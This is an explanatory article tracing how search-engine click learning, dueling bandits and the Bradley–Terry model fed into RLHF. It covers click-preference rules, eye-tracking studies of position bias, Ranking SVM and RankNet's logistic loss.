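# Dueling bandits, learning from search clicks, and the origins of RLHF

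## The basic ideas behind comparisons, clicks and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. People look at pairs of outputs and pick the better one, a separate model learns from their choices to score any output, and the system then learns to produce outputs that score well. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a language model that continues text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

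Researchers on search engines had worked with comparisons for much longer. In 2002 *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, by Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University, showed how to train a search engine on its users' clicks by treating each click as a preference for one result over another. In 2009 he and his colleagues began developing a theory of learning from noisy choices between two options, which they called dueling bandits. The search work and RLHF share a good deal of mathematics, much of it from a statistical model older than either.

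### Why ask for a comparison and not a score

A search engine takes a query and returns an ordered list of documents. The function that orders them is called a ranker, and it usually computes a score for each document and sorts by score. To improve a ranker, engineers need evidence of which documents people want. Earlier methods typically relied on experts to judge the relevance of documents, which was expensive. Users rarely bother to say what they want, but they do click on results, and the engine logs those clicks at almost no cost. Researchers call such evidence implicit feedback because it comes from what people do rather than from asking them.

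Clicks are a poor way to score search results. Most users scan only the first ten or so results, so an excellent document far down the list gets no clicks. Joachims illustrated the problem with data from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. People who judged three of its rankers directly found them substantially different in quality, yet the average position of clicked links was nearly the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users apparently clicked on the most promising links they saw, whether the whole selection was good or bad.

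The same clicks are more informative when treated as comparisons. In Joachims's example, a user searches for "support vector machine" and clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. If she read from the top, she saw result 2 and skipped it before clicking on result 3, so result 3 is probably more relevant to her than result 2. By the same reasoning, result 7 is probably more relevant than results 2, 4, 5 and 6. The three clicks therefore yield five comparisons. None involves result 1, because there was nothing above it to skip, and none shows that any result was good in absolute terms.

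In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) contrasted measuring the utility of a page of results, meaning its value to the user, with comparing two pages. It is unclear how anyone could reliably determine that a page has a utility of 5.6, but an experiment can show that a user prefers one page to another.

Summaries of texts are similarly difficult to score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Reddit post by a nervous young man about to go on his first date, at the beach. One model's summary mentions the date, the beach and that he met the girl a few days ago. Another model's summary includes that it is his first date ever, that they are cycling there and that he is nervous. Whether the second summary gets five points out of seven or six depends on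 how strict the judge is and what the judge has read that morning, but the judge can choose between the two summaries without using a scale.

Comparing outputs is easier than scoring them, so Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained their system on comparisons instead of ratings. Comparisons are still noisy, and their labellers (people paid to compare or rate outputs) agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample. The researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so much of the disagreement came from the task itself rather than careless labelling.

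The advantage of comparisons also has limits. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues found comparisons easier for people only "in some domains". A choice between two summaries records only which one the labeller preferred, not why or by how much. To find out in which ways their summaries were better, Stiennon and colleagues went back to a seven-point scale and had labellers rate coverage, accuracy and coherence separately.

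The two examples differ in why people make their choices, which matters later. Someone who clicks on a search result is choosing for herself, usually without thinking of the click as evidence, while a labeller is paid to follow instructions and answer a question about a text that somebody else will read.

### Bandits, arms and regret

A search engine that learns from its users has to experiment on them, and some experiments will give them worse results than they could have had. Theorists study this trade-off as a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In each round, the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the reward from that arm but not what the others would have given. Regret is the total reward lost, over all rounds, by picking arms other than the best one.

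Suppose a company installs a search system with ten ready-made rankers on its internal network. Each ranker is an arm. If the system settles early on the ranker that looks best, it may never find a better one. If it keeps trying all ten, employees keep getting bad results. *Advancements in Dueling Bandits* (Sui, Zoghi and colleagues, 2018), a survey, describes this as the tension between exploitation (using what already looks good) and exploration (trying arms that look bad to learn more about them). A good algorithm explores enough to find the best arm while its average regret per round falls towards zero.

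An ordinary bandit algorithm needs an observable payoff. A company choosing between advertisements can use revenue, but the internal search system has only clicks. Yue, Broder and colleagues therefore changed the feedback that the learner receives in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009). In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms and finds out only which one won a noisy comparison. For search, this comparison can be done by interleaving, which mixes the results of two rankers into one list and treats clicks as votes between them.

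With this change, the learner can no longer observe its own losses. If the system compares its second-best ranker with its fifth-best, it learns which of the two a user preferred. But Yue and colleagues measure regret by the share of users who would have preferred the best ranker, and that ranker was not in the comparison.

The theory applies to any kind of arm, including rankers, recipes and medical treatments. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* also treat a chatbot's candidate answers as arms, in which case the best arm changes with the user's prompt. When the best arm depends on something the learner observes beforehand, such as a prompt or a search query, the problem is called a contextual dueling bandit.

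### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, one needs a rule that connects the two. The Bradley–Terry model is the commonest. It gives every item a score *s* and takes the chance that item *i* beats item *j* to be

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, each item wins half the time. An item whose score is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time; a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, also give an equivalent form with positive "strengths" in place of scores:

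$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}, \qquad \pi_i = e^{s_i}$$

A lead of 1 in score corresponds to a strength about 2.72 times as great, and 2.72 divided by 3.72 is again 73%.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and whoever uses the model has to choose a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries in their data to zero. The formula also rules out cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the odds multiply, so A must beat C 88% of the time.

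The Bradley-Terry model is named after Ralph Bradley and his co-author Terry, who published it in 1952. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo had set out the same model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives the same history but dates Zermelo's paper to 1929. In 1927, the psychologist Thurstone proposed a similar model that uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, and the two models usually fit data about equally well. Bradley's overview, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main areas of use for such methods.

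Even dated from 1952, the model is fifty years older than Joachims's click paper and sixty-five years older than the paper by Christiano and colleagues. Both lines of research used it. It was one of two standard models that satisfied the assumptions of Yue and colleagues' theory. Christiano and colleagues cited the 1952 paper for their method of turning human choices into rewards, and compared the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The model is still widely used. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) lists ranking sports teams, inferring people's preferences in psychology and aligning AI systems among the applications of ranking from paired comparisons. Because the model is so common, its use in two papers is weak evidence that one drew on the other.

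### RLHF in three steps

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The policy is the part that decides what to do. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, which writes text one small piece at a time. Stiennon and colleagues began with a model that had already learned to summarize Reddit posts by imitating human-written summaries. They then followed three steps, which can be repeated.

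1. Collect comparisons. For each post they drew summaries from several sources, including the starting model, the current policy and the human originals, and sent pairs of them to labellers, who picked the better summary. The data set they released holds 64,832 comparisons.

2. Fit a reward model. This is a network that reads a post and a summary and returns a single number. Its training adjusts the numbers until the difference between two of them predicts, by the Bradley–Terry formula, which summary the labeller chose.

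3. Optimize the policy. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model so that its summaries get high scores from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

For a post *x* and a summary *y*, the quantity that the policy maximizes in the last step is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

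Here *r* is the reward model's score, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The fraction is the new model's probability of writing this summary divided by the starting model's. (The letter π now stands for a policy, not a strength.) The penalty is zero if both models are equally likely to write the summary, and 2.3β if the new model is ten times as likely to write it.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgements and was trained on only certain kinds of summary. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange texts that the reward model scores highly but no labeller would choose. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single way of writing.

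Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from length, since the models trained this way wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the preference for their summaries over the human-written ones by about five percentage points, but those from a 6.7-billion-parameter model were still preferred about 65% of the time.

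Ouyang and colleagues count the steps differently in their account of InstructGPT. Step 1 is the initial training on examples written by people, and step 2 covers both the comparisons and the reward model. Each labeller ranked four to nine answers at once, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

They call their training set-up a "bandit environment" because the model receives one prompt, gives one answer and gets one reward. This is an ordinary bandit, since the reward model supplies a numerical payoff, whereas the learner in a dueling bandit sees only which of two options won. Regret doesn't appear in any of the three steps. It matters for a search engine because trying out a bad ranker fails people who need answers, but labellers are paid to read bad summaries along with good ones.

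### From 2002 to 2022

Six papers mark out the period.

| Year | Paper | What people compare | Where the choices come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Joachims | Results in one list | Users' clicks |
| 2009 | Yue and colleagues | A fixed set of rankers | Clicks, as the model for the theory |
| 2009 | Yue and Joachims | A continuous range of rankers | Clicks in the theory, simulated users in the tests |
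| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Short clips of a system's behaviour | Contractors |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | Labellers |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to prompts | About 40 contractors |

The 2017 paper, from OpenAI and DeepMind, dealt with simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the one that came closer to a short description of the task. A typical choice took three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to define with a hand-written reward. Human time was the scarce resource, and the system needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment.

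The work on clicks and dueling bandits came early enough to have influenced how OpenAI, DeepMind and later Anthropic framed the learning of rewards, but the dates don't establish that it did. Two groups may use the same formula because one learned it from the other, or because both took it from the statistics of the 1950s. A citation shows at most that an author knew of an earlier paper, not that the work would have been different without it. The influence could also have come from academic research on preference-based reinforcement learning, which from about 2011 trained systems on comparisons between actions or whole courses of behaviour.

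## What user studies found that a click means

Joachims's reading of the "support vector machine" search assumes that the user looked at result 2 and passed it over before she clicked result 3. A click log can't confirm this because it doesn't record what anyone looked at, so he and colleagues at Cornell tracked students' eyes as they searched the web. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, compared the students' clicks with where they had looked and with other people's judgments of the same results. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, reanalysed the data in more detail and changed some of the numbers and one conclusion.

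### The Cornell experiment

The students answered ten questions, starting each time from Google. For five questions they had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician, and for the other five they had to find a fact, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. They typed whatever queries they liked and gave their answers aloud. They knew that the researchers were studying how people search the web, but not that the study focused on the results page.

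In the first phase, 34 Cornell undergraduates aged 18 to 23 took part, and the eye tracker produced usable data for 29 of them. Google was the main search engine for 31 of the 34.

The second phase had 22 students, 16 of them with usable data. This time the researchers used a proxy server between the browser and Google to change the order of the results for some students. Six students saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse order. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected that the results had been changed.

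To check the clicks against a separate measure of relevance, the researchers had five judges order the results by how promising their abstracts looked (the title, snippet and address that Google shows for each result). The judges saw the abstracts in random order and could declare ties. Where two judges both had a preference, they agreed on 89.5% of pairs in the first phase and 82.5% in the second. Agreement may have fallen because judges in the second phase had to order results from several queries at once. For that phase, judges also ordered the web pages themselves, and agreed on 86.4% of pairs.

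### Where people looked before they clicked

The researchers counted a result as viewed if a student's gaze rested on it for about a fifth of a second or longer. Students looked at the first two results almost equally often, usually straight away, and then tended to work down the page. Only five or six results fit on the screen, and the ones that required scrolling got much less attention.

Before clicking on result 3, students had looked at result 2 in 82.6% of cases and at result 1 in 73.9%. They had looked at result 4, just below the click, in 47.8%. So Joachims's assumption was mostly right, especially for results close above the click. It was weaker for results further up. When students clicked on result 5, the eye tracker had recorded a look at result 1 only 54.5% of the time. Some of these gaps are measurement error, since the tracker also missed about one in ten looks at result 1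 when students clicked on it.

### Position bias and quality-of-context bias

Relevance affected the students' clicks, but it wasn't the only thing that did. When the results were shown in reverse order, the average position of a clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

Students clicked far more often on the first result than on the second, although they looked at both about equally. This could be because Google usually puts the better result first. To test this, the researchers sorted the results pages by which of the top two abstracts the judges preferred. The table counts pages from the second phase, excluding ties.

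| Order shown | Judges preferred | Clicked only result 1 | Clicked only result 2 | Clicked both | Clicked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Result 1 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Normal | Result 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Swapped | Result 1 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Swapped | Result 2 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 17 |

Position affected how often the better result won. Across both orders, counting only pages where a student clicked on one of the top two results, it won 34 times out of 36 when it was on top and 9 times out of 24 when it was second. The difference was statistically significant in each order separately (*p* = 0.003 in both).

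This is position bias, the tendency to look at and click on higher-placed results whatever their quality. In 2005 Joachims and colleagues called it "trust bias" and concluded that users trust the search engine to put the best result first. In 2007 they concluded only that position influences clicks, and conjectured that trust was the reason. The later wording is safer because the counts show that position matters but not why.

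The other bias, which Joachims and colleagues called quality-of-context bias, is that people who get a worse page click on worse results. The researchers looked up where the judges had ranked each result that a student clicked on, with 1 as the best. In the 2005 analysis, the average rank was 2.67 for the normal and swapped orders and 3.27 for the reversed order. The 2007 analysis compared only the normal and reversed orders and found a smaller but still significant gap, 2.10 against 2.45.

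Together, the two biases make clicks unreliable as grades for documents. A mediocre document can get clicks because it is at the top or because the results around it are worse. Correcting for this would require knowing how much users trust the search engine and how good the other results were, and both are hard to measure. Joachims and colleagues turned instead to the economic theory of revealed preference, in which economists infer from a purchase how the buyer values the available options relative to one another. They likewise treated a click as a choice among the results the user had seen.

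### Five rules for turning clicks into preferences

Suppose a search returns seven results and the user clicks result 3, then 1, then 5. Joachims and colleagues tested five rules for extracting preferences from clicks like these. Below, "3 > 2" means result 3 is more relevant than result 2.

| Rule | What a clicked result beats | Pairs in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Click > Skip Above | Every unclicked result above it | 3 > 2, 5 > 2, 5 > 4 |
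| Last Click > Skip Above | Every unclicked result above it, for the final click only | 5 > 2, 5 > 4 |
| Click > Earlier Click | Every result clicked before it | 1 > 3, 5 > 3, 5 > 1 |
| Click > Skip Previous | The result directly above, if unclicked | 3 > 2, 5 > 4 |
| Click > No-Click Next | The result directly below, if unclicked | 1 > 2, 3 > 4, 5 > 6 |

Click > Skip Above, the rule from Joachims's 2002 paper, records a preference only when the user skipped a higher result and clicked a lower one. This deals with position bias, because trust in the engine can't explain such a click. The rule also compares results only with others on the same page, which deals with quality-of-context bias.

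The next table gives the percentage of pairs on which each rule agreed with a judge, with 95% confidence intervals. Guessing would score 50%. The first three columns use judgments of abstracts, and the last uses judgments of full web pages.

| | Phase 1, normal order | Phase 2, all orders | Phase 2, reversed order | Phase 2, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judges | 89.5 | 82.5 | not given | 86.4 |
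| Click > Skip Above | 80.8 ± 3.6 | 83.1 ± 4.4 | 83.0 ± 6.7 | 78.2 ± 5.6 |
| Last Click > Skip Above | 83.1 ± 3.8 | 83.8 ± 4.6 | 84.6 ± 6.9 | 80.9 ± 5.1 |
| Click > Earlier Click | 67.2 ± 12.3 | 46.9 ± 13.9 | 28.6 ± 27.5 | 64.3 ± 15.4 |
| Click > Skip Previous | 82.3 ± 7.3 | 81.6 ± 9.5 | 79.5 ± 15.4 | 80.7 ± 9.6 |
| Click > No-Click Next | 84.1 ± 4.9 | 70.4 ± 8.0 | 70.0 ± 15.7 | 67.4 ± 8.2 |

Click > Skip Above was right about four times in five, and swapping or reversing the results did not significantly change its accuracy. In the second phase, it agreed with the judges' view of the abstracts about as often as the judges agreed with one another. It agreed less often with their view of the web pages, as expected, since students had seen only the abstracts when deciding whether to click. Comparing these figures with the 77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues reported between their labellers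 and researchers makes the clicks look more reliable than they were, because the tasks were different and the Cornell figures leave out every pair that a judge considered equal.

Users seem to be best informed when they make their last click. In the first phase, the pairs that came only from earlier clicks agreed with the judges 67.1% of the time. Click > Earlier Click extends this idea by assuming that each click improves on the one before, but it was usually wrong on reversed pages. Students scanned those pages more thoroughly, so the researchers suspected that they were well informed even when they made their early clicks.

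Click > No-Click Next has the highest score in the first column, but much of that score comes from the quality of Google's ranking. The rule would score 62.4% even if users always clicked the top result without reading anything. It also produces only pairs that confirm the existing order, so a search engine couldn't learn from it to reorder results. Click > Skip Previous doesn't have this problem, but it yields only 0.37 pairs per query, compared with 1.37 for Click > Skip Above.

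### Queries that drew no clicks

About 40% of the queries in the second phase got no clicks. In the 2007 article, Joachims and colleagues found a use for these queries. If someone ignores every result, rewords the query and then clicks on something, the clicked result is probably better than the top results of the abandoned query. Someone might search for "oed", click on nothing, then try "oxford english dictionary" and click on a result. That result is probably a good answer to "oed" as well, even if the page never uses the abbreviation.

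Ranking the clicked result above the top result of the abandoned query matched the judges' preferences on 83.9% of pairs for abstracts and 85.4% for web pages. The second figure is almost as high as the agreement between judges. Ranking the clicked result above results that the user had skipped on an earlier page, while clicking on something else there, was less reliable. It matched the judges' preferences for abstracts on 70.2% of pairs overall and on 54.6% when the pages were reversed, which is close to guessing. The researchers suspected that memory was the problem, since the earlier results were no longer on the screen.

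This method was easier to use in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the researchers had set the questions and so knew which queries belonged together. A search engine has to infer this. The same difficulty arises with chat assistants, whose users also reword requests that went badly.

### How far the Cornell results reach

The evidence on changed orders comes from very few people. Five students saw swapped results and five saw reversed ones, and each contributed many results pages. The significance tests treat these pages as independent observations, although one student's habits could affect many of them. Several pairs can also come from one query, so Joachims and colleagues advised taking some of their tests "with a grain of salt".

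The students were also young, well educated and used to searching, and they all used one search engine. Its results pages showed ten links, and the proxy had removed the advertisements. The researchers thought that less skilled users might behave quite differently. They didn't test other evidence, such as how long a person stayed on a page, or what happens when people click dishonestly to promote a site.

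A Microsoft experiment soon found position bias among other people using another search engine. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, gave 18 people aged 18 to 50 search tasks on MSN Search. Each task had one best result, which the researchers moved between six positions on the page. For tasks that asked for a fact, the percentages of people who looked at the best result and who clicked on it were as follows.

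| Position of best result | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at it | 94 | 94 | 89 | 44 | 39 | 22 |
| Clicked on it | 89 | 33 | 17 | 17 | 6 | 0 |

Attention explains the low figures on the right, but not those for positions 2 and 4, where nearly everyone looked at the best result and most still didn't click on it. If someone sees the best result in position 2 but clicks on result 1, Click > No-Click Next records a false preference for result 1 over result 2. Click > Skip Above records no preference from the same click, so it loses information but doesn't record an error.

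Researchers still disagree about why people favour the top results. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) contrasts two explanations. People may be saving effort by taking the first acceptable result, or they may read a high position as a sign that the source is trustworthy. Guan and Cutrell leaned towards explaining the preference by confidence in the engine. So did Glick, Seabright and colleagues, who concluded that position affects clicks partly through attention but mainly because people rely on the engine's reputation in place of the individual website's. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, in *In Google we trust*, also attributed the Cornell group's findings to trust. The student participants examined deliberately worsened results more closely, but still did less well than with normal ones.

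### Correcting the bias instead of comparing

Comparisons are not the only remedy for biased clicks. Later researchers estimated the bias and subtracted it. In *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022), the chance of a click on document *d* at position *k* is

$$P(\text{click} \mid d, k) = \alpha_k R_d + \beta_k$$

Here *R* is the chance that a user really prefers the document. At a given position, α sets how strongly that preference affects clicks, and β is the share of clicks that a document gets regardless of preference. Earlier tests by Agarwal and others suggested that including β, which captures trust in the ranking, makes the model more accurate.

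As an invented example, let α be 0.6 at the top two positions, and let β be 0.3 at the first and 0.05 at the second. A document that 20% of users prefer gets clicks from 42% of them if it is first (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3), while one that 50% prefer gets clicks from only 35% if it is second (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.05). The worse document gets more clicks, but anyone who knows α and β can work backwards to 20% and 50%. A search engine can therefore give documents absolute scores if it can estimate the biases well, though the Cornell rules don't need those estimates.

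Agichtein, Brill and Dumais (2006), at Microsoft, tested behavioural data on a much larger scale than the student experiments, using 3,000 queries and 12 million user interactions with a popular search engine. Adding this data improved the accuracy of a competitive ranking algorithm by up to 31%. They used other signals as well as clicks, such as time spent on a page, so the gain doesn't show that the click rules work on their own.

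### Preferences that always oppose the current order

Every preference that Click > Skip Above produces favours a lower result over a higher one, a flaw that its accuracy scores don't reveal. Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, pointed out that a search engine could satisfy all of these preferences by reversing its list. In the worked example, the order 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 agrees with 3 > 2, 5 > 2 and 5 > 4. Each preference may well be right, but a learner trained only on such preferences gets no evidence for the existing order.

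Their solution, FairPairs, groups neighbouring results into pairs, choosing at random whether to start with results 1 and 2 or with results 2 and 3. It then swaps the two results in each pair with 50% probability, so no result moves by more than one place. A click on the lower result of a pair counts as a vote for it over the one above. Over many searches, each result in a pair appears below the other about equally often, so position handicaps both equally, and the one with the higher rate of votes should be more relevant.

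Radlinski and Joachims proved that this works under two assumptions. The first is that users respond to how relevant a document is and not to which document it is. The second is that a change in a document's relevance affects its clicks more than the same change in the document above it. Given enough data on every pair, a learner that makes as few errors as possible will then find the ideal ranking, if one exists.

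They tested the method for about three months on a search engine for the arXiv archive of scientific papers, with 44,399 queries from users who didn't know about the experiment. Position bias appeared there too. Users clicked on the fifth result for only about 5% of queries, but clicked on the fiftieth result more often than that when the engine moved it to first or second place. FairPairs still correctly ranked the fiftieth result below the ones near the top.

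Unlike FairPairs, which compares neighbouring documents, interleaving compares whole rankings. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) traces the dueling-bandit problem to a 2008 study in which Radlinski and others found that comparisons between rankings were more reliable than absolute measures of how people used the results.

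## Training a ranking function on pairs, and the same loss in reward models

The click rules and FairPairs turn a search log into a list of preferences for one document over another on a given query. The list covers only documents that users have already seen, so a search engine can't rank new results by looking them up. The engine needs a ranker that can score any document for any query and that gives the preferred document in each pair the higher score. Training such a ranker from data is called learning to rank.

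In 2002, Joachims did this with a method called Ranking SVM, and in 2005 a group at Microsoft did it with a neural network called RankNet. Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. RankNet's loss is essentially the one that OpenAI and DeepMind later used to train reward models.

### How Ranking SVM works

Most earlier work on machine learning for search sorted documents into "relevant" and "not relevant". Joachims pointed out that nearly all documents are irrelevant to any given query, so a program that always answers "not relevant" is almost always right and of no use. Clicks don't supply such labels anyway. He aimed instead for a ranking that agrees with the user's own order on as many pairs as possible, which he measured with a statistic called Kendall's tau:

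$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

*P* is the number of pairs the two rankings put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. Five documents form ten pairs. If the engine's order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the user's is 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, the two orders differ on three pairs, and tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

The ranker describes each combination of a query *q* and a document *d* by a list of numbers called features, written Φ(*q*, *d*). One feature might be the similarity between the query and the page's title, and another might be 1 if Google puts the page in its top ten and 0 if not. The score is a weighted sum of the features:

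$$s(q,d) = w \cdot \Phi(q,d)$$

Learning means choosing the weights *w*. In Joachims's main experiment, the weight for title similarity was 0.60 and the weight for being in Google's top ten was 0.48. Suppose page A has a title similarity of 0.5 and is in Google's top ten, while page B has a title similarity of 0.9 and isn't. On these two features alone, A scores 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 and B scores 0.54, so A ranks above B.

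If a click shows that the user prefers document *i* to document *j*, the weights should satisfy

$$w \cdot \Phi(q,d_i) > w \cdot \Phi(q,d_j), \quad \text{or} \quad w \cdot \big(\Phi(q,d_i) - \Phi(q,d_j)\big) > 0$$

The second form turns each pair into one list of feature differences. For A and B, the differences are −0.4 and 1, and their weighted sum is −0.24 + 0.48 = 0.24. The learner must find weights that make these sums positive, which is an ordinary classification problem. A support vector machine (SVM) solves such problems by finding the boundary with the widest gap, or margin, between two classes.

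Real clicks contradict one another, so usually no weights satisfy every pair. Finding the weights that violate the fewest pairs is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for large cases. Ranking SVM solves an easier problem. It asks the preferred document to win by at least 1, and allows each pair to fall short by an amount ξ, called slack, at a cost:

$$\text{minimize} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot w + C \sum \xi_{ij}$$

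$$\text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \big(\Phi(q,d_i) - \Phi(q,d_j)\big) \ge 1 - \xi_{ij}, \qquad \xi_{ij} \ge 0$$

If a user preferred A to B, the slack would be 0.76, the amount by which the lead of 0.24 falls short of 1. A pair in the wrong order has a slack of more than 1, so the total slack is never smaller than the number of misordered pairs, and reducing it lowers the upper limit on that number. The term *w* · *w* penalizes large weights. Without it, the learner could turn a tiny lead into a lead of 1 by scaling up all the weights. The constant *C* sets how much errors matter relative to the size of the weights. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

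Each pair consists of two documents for the same query, so a score of 0.78 for one query and 0.54 for another cannot be used to tell which document is better. Reward models for summaries have the same limitation, since labellers compare two summaries of the same post.

### The test on Striver

Joachims tested the method on Striver, a search engine he built that had no index of its own. Striver sent each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, Altavista and Hotbot, collected the top 100 links from each, and ranked the combined set. Its features were mostly easy to compute. Thirty-eight described the link's position in the five engines, three measured how well the query matched the link's text and address, and about 20,000 described properties such as the page's domain and country.

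He first used Striver for all his own searches in October 2001, which gave him 112 queries with at least one click. He extracted pairs from these with the rule Click > Skip Above. For every clicked link, he also added 50 pairs stating that it was better than another link chosen at random from the candidates. These extra pairs kept the learned ranking fairly close to the original ones, which counteracted the reward that Click > Skip Above gives for reversing the list. On queries held back from training, the learned ranker's error rate fell to around 10%, well below those of Google and MSNSearch. The test put those two engines at a disadvantage because they had supplied the displayed list, and Click > Skip Above yields only pairs that contradict it.

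About 20 researchers and students in the artificial intelligence unit at the University of Dortmund then took part in a live test. Their searches between 31 October and 20 November 2001 produced 260 training queries. Striver then mixed the learned ranking with one of three others until 2 December and recorded which of the two got more clicks. One of the three, Toprank, listed every engine's first result, then every engine's second result, and so on.

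| Learned ranking against | More clicks on learned | Fewer clicks on learned | Equal clicks | No clicks | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 | 88 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 40 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 52 |

All three differences were significant at the 95% level. The comparison with Toprank is more informative than the one with Google. Striver used Google's ranking and four others, so it might have beaten Google just by combining them, but Toprank combined the same five without learning. The learned ranker also used the text of the links, which may account for some of its lead. The significance test assumes that the queries are independent, although they came from a small group of colleagues.

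Because the ranker is a weighted sum, Joachims could see from the weights which features raised or lowered a link's score. Links scored higher if their titles matched the query, if they were in Google's top ten, or if they led to pages from CiteSeer (a library of scientific papers) or from Germany. They scored lower if they had long addresses or if no engine had ranked them first. These preferences suit computer scientists in Dortmund, and he presented the result as a case for tailoring search to small groups. It is little evidence of how well the ranker would work for anyone else.

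### Learning from query chains

Striver could only reorder links that the five engines had found, so preferences between results couldn't help if the right page wasn't among them. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) addressed this with query chains, which are sequences of reworded searches, such as "oed" followed by "oxford english dictionary". On the Cornell University library's website, people looking for the Lexis Nexis database often typed "Lexis Nexus" first, so a click after the corrected search could serve as feedback on the misspelled one.

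They treated any two queries from the same internet address within half an hour as part of one chain. This was correct for 91.6% of the pairs they checked by hand. A trained classifier raised that to 94.3%, but they judged the gain too small to justify the extra computing. From June to December 2004, the library's search engine recorded 9,949 queries and 7,429 clicks. These yielded 120,134 preferences, of which only 45,610 came from the rules that don't use chains.

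Radlinski and Joachims gave Ranking SVM a feature for every combination of a word and a document. The ranker could then learn to associate a word such as "nexus" with a page that doesn't contain it. Radlinski and Joachims also set a minimum for the weights on a document's original position, so that the ranker couldn't simply reverse the list. A document therefore moves up only if the clicks supply enough evidence.

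In a live test with about 1,200 queries per comparison, users favoured the new ranking on 32% of queries and the original on 20%. When the new ranking was compared with one trained without chains, users favoured the new ranking on 17% of queries and the other on 13%. Both differences were significant at the 99% level, though users showed no preference on most queries in the second comparison.

### RankNet and the logistic loss

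RankNet replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and the margin with a probability. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, let the network give each document a score, then used the logistic function to turn the difference between two scores into the chance that one document should rank above the other. With *o* for the difference *s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*, this chance is

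$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{o}}{1 + e^{o}}$$

The training data gives a target probability for each pair, written P̄. It is 1 if document *i* should come first, 0 if document *j* should, and ½ if they are equally good. The loss is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits a target:

$$C = -\bar{P} \log P_{ij} - (1 - \bar{P}) \log(1 - P_{ij}) = -\bar{P}\,o + \log(1 + e^{o})$$

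For each pair, training runs the network on both documents and adjusts its weights to widen or narrow the gap between the scores. If document *i* should come first, the slope of the loss with respect to *o* is −(1 − *P<sub>ij</sub>*). The size of this slope is the probability that the network gave to the wrong order, so a pair it already orders correctly with 99% confidence changes it very little. Once trained, the network scores documents one at a time, which is much faster than comparing every pair.

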